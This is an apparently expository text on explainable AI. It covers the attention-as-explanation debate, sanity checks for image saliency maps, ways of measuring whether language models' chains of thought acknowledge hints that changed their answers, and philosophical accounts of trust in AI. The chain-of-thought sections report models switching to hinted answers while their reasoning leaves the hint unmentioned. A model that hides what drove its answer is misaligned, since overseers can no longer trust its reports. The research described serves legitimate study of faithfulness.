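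Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. To test agreement, they used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, to compare attention with gradients and with the change in output after removing each word. On film reviews, attention's average correlation was about 0.44 with gradients and 0.34 with word removal. On posts about baseball and hockey, it was as low as 0.07 with gradients for one of the two classes. When the encoder processed each word separately instead of in context, correlations with gradients were higher, at about 0.67 for the film reviews and up to 0.79 for the sports posts.

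For the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the prediction. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost the same, and they report that this was very often possible. In one negative film review, the model gave most weight to "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the model's output was 0.01 either way. Shuffling the weights for this review changed the output by a median of 0.006.

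Changing the attention weights can leave a model's output unchanged if its encoder reads words in context. Suppose the encoder turns each word of "what a waste" into one number, and the output is the average of these numbers, weighted by attention. If the encoder treats the words separately, the numbers might be 0, 0 and −1. Weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 then give −0.8, and moving the largest weight to "what" gives −0.1. But an encoder that reads words in context can make each number reflect the sentiment of the whole phrase. If all three numbers are −0.8, every set of weights gives −0.8. This would also help explain why attention agreed better with gradients when the encoder processed words separately.

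Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first test but objected to the second for two reasons. First, Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, one text at a time, after training. A trained model computes its own weights, and nobody had shown a model that would compute the alternatives. Second, they argued that attention provides one possible explanation, so finding another doesn't refute it.

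Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In the first, they gave every word equal weight. On news articles this lowered F1, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the model barely needed attention and changing the weights could prove little. On hospital records of diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. In the second test, they trained eight models with different random seeds to see how much the attention weights vary without deliberate changes. The weights varied widely for records of patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those records less impressive.

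In the third test, they trained a new model, the adversary, to match the original's predictions while using different attention weights. It minimised

loss = (difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention)

where λ sets how much the second goal counts. On film reviews, one adversary's predictions differed from the original's by an average of 0.014, while its attention differed by 0.405 on a scale that ends at about 0.693. So trained models can produce alternative weights, but these were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had set by hand.

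For the fourth test, they imposed fixed weights on a simple network that processed each word separately, and measured its F1.

| Weights used by the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
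| From an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than the adversary's in three of the four cases. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention learns something meaningful about how words relate to the prediction. But F1 compares the simple network's answers with the correct labels, so the test shows that the weights pick out informative words, not that the original model relied on them. Weights based on passages that human annotators marked might do just as well. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against relying on correct labels because a faithful explanation should also work when the model is wrong.

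Much of the dispute depends on whether attention is supposed to be the only explanation of a prediction or one of several. If it is supposed to be the only one, a very different set of weights that gives the same prediction refutes the claim. If it is one of several, critics have to test the original weights themselves. More than one explanation can be true, as with the refused loan applicant's counterfactuals about income and debt. But the weaker claim is harder to refute, and its defenders need to specify what the explanation has to get right. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that if it only has to be plausible, researchers should ask people. They concede that the adversarial weights are a reason for caution for anyone who wants one faithful account of how the model linked inputs to outputs.

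A year later, all four researchers together published FRESH, a method that avoids the dispute because the scores it uses to choose words don't have to be faithful.

Researchers still disagree about whether attention explains a model's behavior. A 2025 physics paper, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons*, reports a consensus that attention maps are at least an explanation of a model's workings, but *LLMs Explain't* (2026) questions whether they are evidence of reasoning about individual words at all. Many researchers now combine attention with other information. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith removed words to see how quickly the decision flipped, and found that attention combined with its gradient identified important words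 better than attention alone. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) says that such combinations generally perform better. Some researchers keep attention as the explanation but test it by deleting text. For example, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) removes the sentences with the most attention from a legal case and checks whether the prediction changes.

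The models have also changed. The 2019 classifiers had one set of attention weights per text, but even the small version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers, and each computes its own weights. Researchers have to choose among these sets of weights or combine them to get a heatmap they can test. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the question contested and tests it by shifting 16–24% of the attention in models that generate text, then checking whether the models' behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

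### Three tests for image attributions

Researchers test image heatmaps in at least three ways: they randomise the network's weights, delete the parts of the image that the map ranks highest, or retrain a network on images without those parts. The results can conflict. For example, in an invented version of the horse classifier that relied on copyright tags, half the photographs show a horse, and every horse photograph has a tag in one corner. The classifier relies only on the tag. Each photograph has four parts: the animal, the corner, the ground and the sky.

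One heatmap, the tag map, ranks the parts of a photograph by how much they affected the output. The corner comes first, and the other three parts tie at zero. Suppose the software breaks the tie by putting the ground second. The other heatmap, the contrast map, ranks the parts by how much they stand out to the eye, without using the classifier. It puts the animal first and the corner second. For simplicity, each test blanks the same parts of every photograph.

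| Test | Tag map | Contrast map |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the weights: does the map change? | Yes | No |
| Blank the top part: "horse" score, originally 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Blank the top two parts and retrain: accuracy, originally 95% | 95% | 50% |

The tag map does better on the first two tests, but the contrast map does better on the third, where a large fall in accuracy counts as success. For the tag map, the third test blanks the corner and the ground, so a new network can still learn to recognise the animal. Blanking the animal and the corner for the contrast map leaves the network nothing to learn from, so it has to guess. If the software had broken the tie in favour of the animal, the test would have blanked the same parts for both maps and they would have scored the same.

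**Randomising the weights.** Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a network's parameters contain what it has learned, so a map meant for debugging should change when they do. To test this, they randomise all the weights, either at once or layer by layer, or randomise only one layer. A gradient map of f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ passes, because the gradient is (w₁, w₂). They also compare maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM perform very well on other measures but produce maps that do not depend on the model's parameters or training data.

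Passing this test proves little, since a map of random numbers computed from the weights would also change completely. Failing it is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that the result depends on the images. The researchers made images containing more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to label them by only one of the objects, so they knew what a good map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test. Perhaps the results differ because, in a photograph of a single object, maps from a trained and a random network both trace that object's outline.

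One test deletes parts of the image and measures how much the network's score falls. It examines the network that people want to explain, but it uses unnatural pictures. The score may fall because a photograph with a grey rectangle in it is strange, rather than because the missing part mattered. The test also relies on the linearity assumption, so it can miss an important part if the same information appears elsewhere in the image.

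**Retraining without those parts.** Hooker and colleagues introduced this test as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Retraining on blanked photographs should make them familiar inputs, but it also produces a different network. The test therefore measures whether the remaining parts contain enough information to learn the task, which is a fact about the data. In the example, the original classifier ignored the animal, but the retrained one uses it. The shape of the blanked area can also be a clue, because a horse-shaped hole may be enough to identify a horse.

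### One set of answers, three rates of faithfulness

For chains of thought, researchers can avoid part of the problem by introducing an influence themselves. They ask a language model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. A person or an automated grader still has to judge what counts as an acknowledgement.

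Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much that judgement matters. The study used 498 questions and 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The five kinds of hint were a suggestion from an authority such as a professor (sycophancy), the model's own supposed earlier answer (consistency), information in the question's metadata, information about how a grader would mark the answer, and improperly obtained information. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Young applied three classifiers to all of them:

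1. A set of 38 text patterns searched for explicit references to the hint, such as "the professor suggested".
2. A pipeline used the same patterns, then asked a panel of three language models to vote on the cases that the patterns had missed.
3. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

The patterns classified 74.4% of the cases as faithful, the pipeline 82.6% and Sonnet 69.7%. The models' ranking changed too.

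| Model | Patterns | Pipeline (rank) | Sonnet (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% (1st) | 68.3% (7th) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% (2nd) | 89.9% (1st) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% (4th) | 74.8% (5th) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% (12th) | 39.7% (12th) |

A paper that used only the pipeline would rank Qwen3.5-27B as the most faithful of the 12 models, while one that used only Sonnet would rank it in the bottom half. The two rankings partly agree, with a rank correlation of 0.67, but with only 12 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.90.

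The figure for the patterns is less certain than the other two. Young's rates for individual models do average about 74%, weighted by the number of cases, but the rates for individual kinds of hint, which cover the same 10,276 cases, average about 82%, so the two sets of rates cannot both be right. Young's case counts do reproduce the figures for the pipeline and Sonnet.

The classifiers disagreed most about sycophancy hints. The pipeline counted 97.3% of those cases as faithful, and Sonnet 53.9%.

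| Sycophancy hints | Sonnet: faithful | Sonnet: unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: faithful | 1,095 | 883 | 1,978 |
| Pipeline: unfaithful | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 1,097 | 937 | 2,034 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two classifiers agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

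The classifiers agreed on 1,095 + 54 = 1,149 cases, or 0.565 of the total. To find chance agreement, suppose each classifier kept its overall rate but assigned its verdicts at random. Both would answer "faithful" in 0.972 × 0.539 = 0.524 of cases and "unfaithful" in 0.028 × 0.461 = 0.013, which adds up to 0.537. So

κ = (0.565 − 0.537) ÷ (1 − 0.537) = 0.028 ÷ 0.463 = 0.06

Almost all of the disagreement comes from Sonnet's stricter standard. The pipeline accepted 1,978 cases and Sonnet accepted 1,097, all but two of which the pipeline also accepted. With those totals, kappa could not have been higher than about 0.064 even if the pipeline had accepted all 1,097, so the low kappa does not mean that the two classifiers were almost unrelated.

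Grader hints show the opposite pattern. The overall rates are close, at 80.6% for the pipeline and 77.7% for Sonnet, and Young concludes that the choice of classifier barely matters there. That is true of the average, but the two classifiers disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 individual cases (19%). The pipeline alone accepted 313 and Sonnet alone accepted 230, so the disagreements largely cancel out in the overall rates.

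### Mention and dependence

Young attributes the disagreements to two standards for a faithful chain of thought. *Mention* requires only that the text refer to the hint, while *dependence* requires the text to present the hint as a reason for the answer. In a typical case, the chain of thought notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and also arrives at B. The patterns classify this as faithful because the text mentions the professor, but Sonnet classifies it as unfaithful because the text presents the chemistry as the reason for the answer.

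Sonnet isn't always stricter than the pipeline. With metadata hints, Sonnet accepted 69.9% of cases and the pipeline accepted 60.4%. In one case, a model wrote that answer D seemed most consistent with the "expected format". The phrase matched none of the pipeline's patterns, but Sonnet counted it as an indirect reference to the metadata.

Young considers both readings defensible and does not claim that any classifier is correct. Dependence seems closer to the usual meaning of faithfulness when the aim is to explain why the model gave its answer. The model had given a different answer before it received the professor's suggestion, so a chain of thought that explains the new answer only by the chemistry probably leaves out what changed it. Mention is enough for a reader who only wants to know that the hint was there and will judge its effect independently.

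Neither standard directly tests what caused a model's answer. Sonnet reads the same text as the other classifiers, so its verdict is about what the chain of thought presents as a reason, not what happened inside the model. Some of the 10,276 switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint, because an uncertain answer can change for other reasons. In those cases, a chain of thought that doesn't give the hint as a reason would be accurate, but the test would count it as unfaithful.

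### The 39% figure for DeepSeek-R1

In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 39% of the time. On Young's data, the same model scored 74.8% with Sonnet and 94.8% with the pipeline. Young's introduction applies the 39% figure to sycophancy hints alone, but the companion paper, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), gives it as the rate across six kinds of hint, which fits Chen and colleagues' design.

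Young's claim that the three numbers measure different constructs is well supported only for the last two. Both come from the same transcripts, so the classifier must account for the 20-point difference between them. Chen and colleagues used a different prompt, model version and Sonnet-based classifier, and the published rates can't show how much each of these contributed to the gap between 39% and 74.8%.

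How researchers average the results also affects the rate. Young pools all the cases, so the hints that changed the most answers count most. This gives Sonnet an overall rate of 69.7%, but weighting the five kinds of hint equally would lower it to 63.3%. Using keyword searches, the companion paper also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text and about 28.6% of their final answers. Two studies of the same model could therefore report very different rates if one checked its thinking text and the other checked only its final answers.

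### Whether training for one measure improves the others

If several tests measure the same thing, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues tried this with three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026). They left out hint tests because the results depend on how researchers decide whether a model has acknowledged the hint, as Young had found.

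Four of Sun and colleagues' tests alter a model's chain of thought and measure how the probability of its original answer changes. These tests cut the text short, insert a mistake, replace the text with meaningless symbols, or paraphrase it. If the chain is faithful, the first three changes should lower the probability, because they remove or damage reasoning that the model relied on. A paraphrase should leave the answer unchanged. In a fifth test, researchers train the model to forget the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning and check whether its answer changes. Sun and colleagues call the first four tests contextual and the fifth parametric.

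For each question, they sampled several chains of thought, scored them on one test, and trained the model on the highest-scoring chain. One version of the method also trained the model to avoid the lowest-scoring chain. Training on one of the four contextual tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on a set of science questions and 51 of 72 on a set of logic questions. If the tests were unrelated, about half the scores would probably rise anyway, so this is evidence of some overlap but not that the tests are interchangeable. The gains were also small, averaging less than 0.02 on the other three tests for each training target, on a scale from −1 to 1.

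A model can improve on some faithfulness tests while getting worse on another. Training on inserted mistakes worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Two extreme models show why. A model that ignores its chain of thought gives the same answer after every paraphrase, so it scores perfectly on paraphrasing but zero on the other three tests. A model that reacts to any change in wording does well on those three and badly on paraphrasing. When Sun and colleagues merged pairs of trained versions of one model, all six merged models scored higher than the original on the other three tests and worse on paraphrasing.

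Training on the parametric test carried over more consistently. It improved contextual scores in 24 of 30 comparisons on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions, so Sun and colleagues recommend it as a training target. Training on contextual tests improved the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases. Some of these gains may not reflect greater faithfulness, because accuracy on the science questions also rose in every configuration, and a model that is more confident in its answers has more probability to lose when someone damages its reasoning. The study covers only multiple-choice questions, and the researchers state that they measured how far the tests agree, not whether any of them is valid.

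### Whether one test is simply better

Tests that intervene on the model or its inputs seem better than tests based only on its text, because faithfulness concerns what produced the output. This is a good reason not to rely on Young's classifiers alone. But it doesn't let researchers resolve these conflicts by keeping one best test and dropping the rest as bad, because deletion, retraining, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing are all interventions.

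Researchers could also choose a test by comparing it with an outside standard. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) took cases in which a hint had changed the answer and had four language models judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. They judged that it did in 89.4% of cases from Qwen3-8B and 54.3% from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The researchers then checked which automatic measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. Gradient-based measures did, and so did one based on how well a separate model could predict the answer from the chain of thought. But a measure of how much the answer probabilities change when the chain of thought is hidden ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B as more faithful. Jia and colleagues conclude that this measure is unreliable on its own.

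That conclusion depends on accepting acknowledgement as the standard. The measure that failed is meant to test necessity, or whether the model needs its chain of thought to reach the answer. A model could acknowledge a hint and still be able to copy the hinted answer without writing any reasoning. The measure's result and the model's acknowledgement would then both be accurate. Jia and colleagues themselves treat necessity as logically independent of completeness, which requires the chain of thought to include everything in the prompt that affects the answer. The comparison also involves only two models, so a measure with no validity would have an even chance of ranking them correctly.

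A better way to judge a measure of faithfulness is to try it on cases where researchers know the truth because they built it in. The images with two objects are such cases, as are Koenen and Wright's simulated data with known contributions. For chains of thought, Sun and colleagues describe a study in which Zaman and Srivastava edited models to produce pairs of faithful and unfaithful chains, then checked whether each measure ranked the faithful one higher. Such experiments can expose a bad measure, but they are weaker evidence that a measure will work elsewhere, because one that detects a planted shortcut may miss a shortcut that arose in ordinary training.

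Even a test that passed every such check would be suited to only one question. If the owners of the horse classifier want to know whether a replacement could work without the copyright tags, they can delete the tags and retrain, because the new network will learn from whatever is left. Finding out why the current classifier labelled a particular photograph "horse" requires a test of that classifier, because retraining produces a different one.

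## What it means to trust an AI system

A faithful explanation gives a user accurate information about a model, but the user still has to decide whether to act on the model's output. Researchers often describe this decision as a matter of trust. Depending on the paper, trust can mean a willingness to take a risk, an attitude, a belief that a system will keep a particular commitment, or a habit of not checking.

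### Willingness, attitude and reliance

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives a widely used definition from research on workplaces. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Trust differs from cooperation, because an employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts if a manager would punish any betrayal. It also differs from predictability, because a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but that does not make employees willing to bring it.

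In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour such as reliance.

Whether someone relies on a system also depends on things other than trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. A loan officer may follow a model she distrusts because the bank's rules require it. Counting how often officers follow the model therefore measures reliance, and drawing conclusions about trust requires further evidence.

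The two definitions are compatible, as Wisniewski and colleagues illustrate with a navigation system. A driver thinks the system is likely to get her there on time (the attitude), so she is willing to follow its route (the intention). They suggest calling the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" so that "trust" does not have to cover both.

Lee and See also sort the information that supports trust into performance (what the system does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). Explanations of a model's outputs are mostly about process. The refused loan applicant could understand the bank's whole formula and still not know how often applicants with a score of 60 repay their loans.

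### Trust that a system will keep a contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) argues that people always trust an AI system to do something in particular. The paper calls this expected behavior a contract, even if no one has written it down. For example, a contract might be that the system is accurate, or that it doesn't discriminate by race. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system if they believe it can keep the contract and accept being vulnerable to its actions.

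In their view, trust requires a perceived risk, so an experiment that merely asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust. They applied this standard to the ERASER benchmark for rationales. Only two or three of its seven tasks were hard enough for people to need help and also had consequences if the model was wrong.

Trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, a researcher can measure trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. Suppose three loan officers use a model that is right 90% of the time, and the bank secretly replaces it with one that is right 60% of the time. After a few months, each officer estimates how often the model is right.

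| Officer | Estimate for the 90% model | Estimate for the 60% model |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, who follows up her loans | 90% | 60% |
| Ben, who likes the interface | 90% | 90% |
| Cleo, who follows up only some loans | 99% | 85% |

Ben's trust is unwarranted even when his estimate is correct, because he would trust the model just as much if it were worse. Cleo's trust responds to the model's quality, so it meets the definition of warranted trust, but it is too high both times. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) object more generally that a causal link between trustworthiness and trust does not justify any specific level of trust. A study that checks only whether trust responds to a change in the model could therefore miss Cleo's error.

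Jacovi, Miller and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Extrinsic trust comes from evidence about behaviour, such as test results or a long record. Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand the model's true reasoning and to find that it matches their idea of good reasoning for the task. The bank's letter cannot produce intrinsic trust because it misdescribes the model's reasoning. Even a small, readable decision tree cannot produce it in someone who has no idea what good reasoning for the task looks like.

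### Trust as relying without checking

Ferrario and Loi define trusting a system as relying on it with little or no monitoring. They describe four doctors who use a diagnostic system. One knows its error patterns well and has stopped checking its outputs. A more careful doctor thinks equally well of the system but still checks. An enthusiast doesn't check because colleagues praised the system, and a newcomer checks everything because he has no opinion of it yet. The enthusiast trusts the system more than the careful doctor does, although the careful doctor has better reasons for his opinion.

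In the best kind of trust, according to Ferrario and Loi, a person justifiably believes that the system is trustworthy and monitors it less as a result. Explanations would have to produce both the belief and the reduced monitoring to increase this kind of trust, and Ferrario and Loi doubt that they do. An explanation doesn't show how reliable a model is, and a doctor who examines an explanation is still monitoring the model.

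They think explanations can more plausibly increase patients' trust in the doctor and the system as a pair. Suppose a dermatologist and an AI system disagree about a skin lesion. The system is more accurate than he is on average, so he hesitates to overrule it. A heatmap then shows that the system relied on pixels far from the lesion, and he follows his own judgement. If explanations help doctors catch such errors instead of trusting the system completely, the pair becomes more reliable and patients have reason to trust it.

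### Whether machines can be trusted at all

Some philosophers think it makes no sense to trust a machine. In 1986 Annette Baier argued that trusting people involves relying on their goodwill, which is why we feel betrayed when they let us down and not merely disappointed, as we would be by a broken shelf. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the argument that critics have built on this idea:

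1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations towards the person trusting it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. So AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

On this view, AI systems can't be untrustworthy either, because the concept doesn't apply to them. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI, called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense". Mark Ryan recommends aiming for reliable AI rather than trustworthy AI.

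Defenders can reject the first premise. On accounts such as Ferrario and Loi's, trust depends on how well a system performs and whether users have good grounds for their beliefs about it. Critics can answer that this is only reliance, since people also judge whether a laptop battery will last. Ferrario and Loi would say that trust is *unmonitored* reliance. But most people rely on their seat belts without ever checking them, and someone who thinks trust requires goodwill would not call that trust. Zanotti and colleagues conclude that examples cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which relationships are examples of trust.

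Jacovi, Miller and colleagues defend the word differently. They accept that AI systems have no intentions, but point out that people attribute intentions to them anyway, so their attitude is more than reliance on a tool. This is a good reason to study the attitude, but critics can reply that it is a mistake. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* (2023) observes that someone who agrees with Ryan can still accept that people adopt similar attitudes towards machines and trusted humans. Both sides can therefore accept an experiment showing that an explanation raised users' trust, though they would disagree about whether that attitude is appropriate towards a machine.

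Zanotti and colleagues propose a separate notion of trust for machines. Like trust between people, it applies when someone is vulnerable and requires more than reliability. For people the additional requirement may be goodwill, while for machines it is a set of ethically important features such as fairness, transparency and respect for users' autonomy. Their example is AI for detecting skin cancer, which has matched or outperformed doctors in tests. Some of these systems have been much less accurate on dark skin, which a high average score can hide.

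Ryan could reply that regulators can demand fair and transparent systems without calling them trustworthy, a word that may encourage people to think software has goodwill. Those who base trust on performance can reply that fairness is one more contract that a system may or may not fulfil. This would cover the skin cancer example, although someone still has to decide which contracts matter. The practical difference between the proposals is then fairly small, but readers need to know that "trustworthy" in Zanotti and colleagues' sense implies nothing about a machine's motives.

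### Trust in what?

A loan officer may trust a prediction, the model, an explanation and the developer to different degrees. She might trust a model that is right 95% of the time but reject an applicant's score because someone entered the income in the wrong currency. Trusting an explanation means believing that it correctly shows what influenced the output. A heatmap that reveals that a model is untrustworthy deserves this kind of trust.

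Trust in the developer is ordinary trust between people, so the developer's goodwill is relevant even for those who think machines can't be trusted. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues exclude trust in the developer from their account, including their definition of warranted trust. A user who rates their trust in "the system" 6 out of 7 may be thinking partly of the company that made it.

Even trust in the model can be too broad a category. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who is confident that his word processor will handle simple documents and equally confident that it will crash on long ones. A single overall trust rating would hide both expectations.

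### Huskies, wolves and less trust

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, distinguishes two of these objects. It defines trusting a *prediction* as trusting it enough to act on it, and trusting a *model* as trusting it to behave reasonably once deployed. Both definitions use the word "trust", so they do not explain what trust is. The researchers explain individual predictions to help users decide whether to trust them, and explain a varied set of predictions that together cover the model's most important features to help users decide whether to trust the model.

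They tested trust in predictions without involving people. They randomly labelled a quarter of the features untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. A simulated user who saw only the explanation then had to identify these predictions. LIME did better than three alternatives on both datasets and with all four types of model. This is evidence that its explanations captured how the models depended on those features, so the test came closer to measuring faithfulness than to measuring whether people trust the predictions.

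To study trust in a model, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were graduate students who had taken at least one machine-learning course. They saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The algorithm misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The researchers asked whether the students trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the same photographs with LIME's explanations and repeated the questions.

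| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The fall in trust from 37% to 11% was a success here, but it would have been a failure if the researchers had been trying to raise trust. The students also had to trust the explanations to lose trust in the model, so a single rating of "trust in the system" could have hidden two opposite changes.

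The experiment included no good model, so the result doesn't show that LIME helps people tell good models from bad ones. Explanations that made people suspicious of every model would have produced the same fall. The experiment also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. The students had nothing to lose by trusting the classifier, so Jacovi, Miller and colleagues would not count their answers as measurements of trust.

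Elsewhere in the paper, Ribeiro and colleagues count *more* trust as a benefit. An image classifier had labelled an acoustic guitar as electric, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. They write that this kind of explanation enhances trust in the classifier because it shows that the mistake was reasonable. This is consistent with the wolf experiment if the aim is for people to trust models as much as is warranted. But Ribeiro and colleagues did not ask anyone about the guitar, so their claim that trust would rise is untested.

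Another of their experiments is better evidence that explanations help people choose between models. Two classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. One relied on accidental clues, such as the word "Posting" in the headers. The researchers had removed many such clues from the other classifier's training data.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
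|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Online workers compared explanations from both classifiers on a handful of posts and were good at choosing the classifier that did better on the new pages. Distrusting models in general would not have helped them, because they had to choose between the two.

This experiment also complicates Ferrario and Loi's claim that people can assess a model's reliability without explanations. The wrong classifier scored higher on the usual accuracy test, but the explanations pointed to the right one. But Ribeiro and colleagues knew which was right only because they had collected better test data. Explanations seem most useful for judging reliability when such data are not available.

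### More trust, calibrated trust and trustworthiness

"Explanations build trust" can refer to three aims: more trust, appropriate trust, or trustworthiness. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) collected statements from the literature and found that many say explanations increase trust, while more cautious ones refer to "appropriate" trust. They argue that developers should usually give priority to trustworthiness.

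A company that wants people to use its product naturally wants them to trust it more, whether or not the product is good. Kästner and colleagues give three reasons why an explanation may not increase trust. The user may already trust the system completely, the explanation may reveal a fault, or the user may be unable to understand the explanation or use it to judge the system.

*Calibrated trust* matches what the system can do. Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost their potential benefits. Good calibration also requires more than a correct average level of trust. If users rate their trust at 5.1 out of 7 for a system that is right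 95% of the time and 4.9 for one that is right 55% of the time, they are barely distinguishing between the two. Lee and See call this poor resolution.

*Trustworthiness* is mainly a property of the system. A judge may trust a racist risk-assessment system, and an elderly driver may distrust a trustworthy navigation system. Kästner and colleagues prioritize trustworthiness partly because designers have more control over it than over users' attitudes, and partly because a bad system is likely to do harm whether or not people trust it. They also expect people to trust a system more over time if it works well.

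| Aim | Success with a good model | Success with a bad model | Result for the wolf classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trust | Trust rises | Trust rises | Failure |
| Calibrated trust | Trust rises if it was too low | Trust falls if it was too high | Success |
| Trustworthiness | Users gain good grounds for believing it works | Someone repairs it | Not tested |

Whether explanations make a system more trustworthy depends on how trustworthiness is defined, so two papers could disagree about this even with identical data. For Kästner and colleagues, a system is trustworthy to a person if it works properly and the person would be justified in believing so. A cancer detector could therefore be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about it. A good explanation could make it trustworthy to the oncologist without changing its outputs. Ferrario and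 Loi equate trustworthiness with reliability, so for them the same explanation would not change the detector's trustworthiness.

Kästner and colleagues describe their claim as theoretical, because a survey cannot measure whether a belief *would be* justified. The claim is plausible when an explanation shows whether a model relies on sensible features, but weaker when the user needs to know how often the model is right.

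### Whether explanation and trust pull apart

*Attitudinal Tensions* argues that organisations cannot fully achieve both explainable and trusted AI. It claims that people who make decisions with the help of an AI system benefit from explanations only if they monitor the system and think critically about the reasons it gives. Trust, by contrast, involves a disposition to put questions about the system's reliability out of mind, an idea the paper takes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Nobody can question a system and put those questions aside at the same time.

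The argument works for some senses of trust but not others.

| Sense of trust | Does examining an explanation critically conflict with it? |
|---|---|
| Willingness to be vulnerable (Mayer and colleagues) | No, a person can be willing to take a risk and still check |
| Attitude that the system will help (Lee and See) | No, checking may strengthen or weaken the attitude |
| Belief that it will keep a contract (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues) | No, understanding its reasoning is one source of the belief |
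| Reliance with little monitoring (Ferrario and Loi) | Yes, to the extent that the person checks |
| Unquestioning attitude (Nguyen) | Yes |

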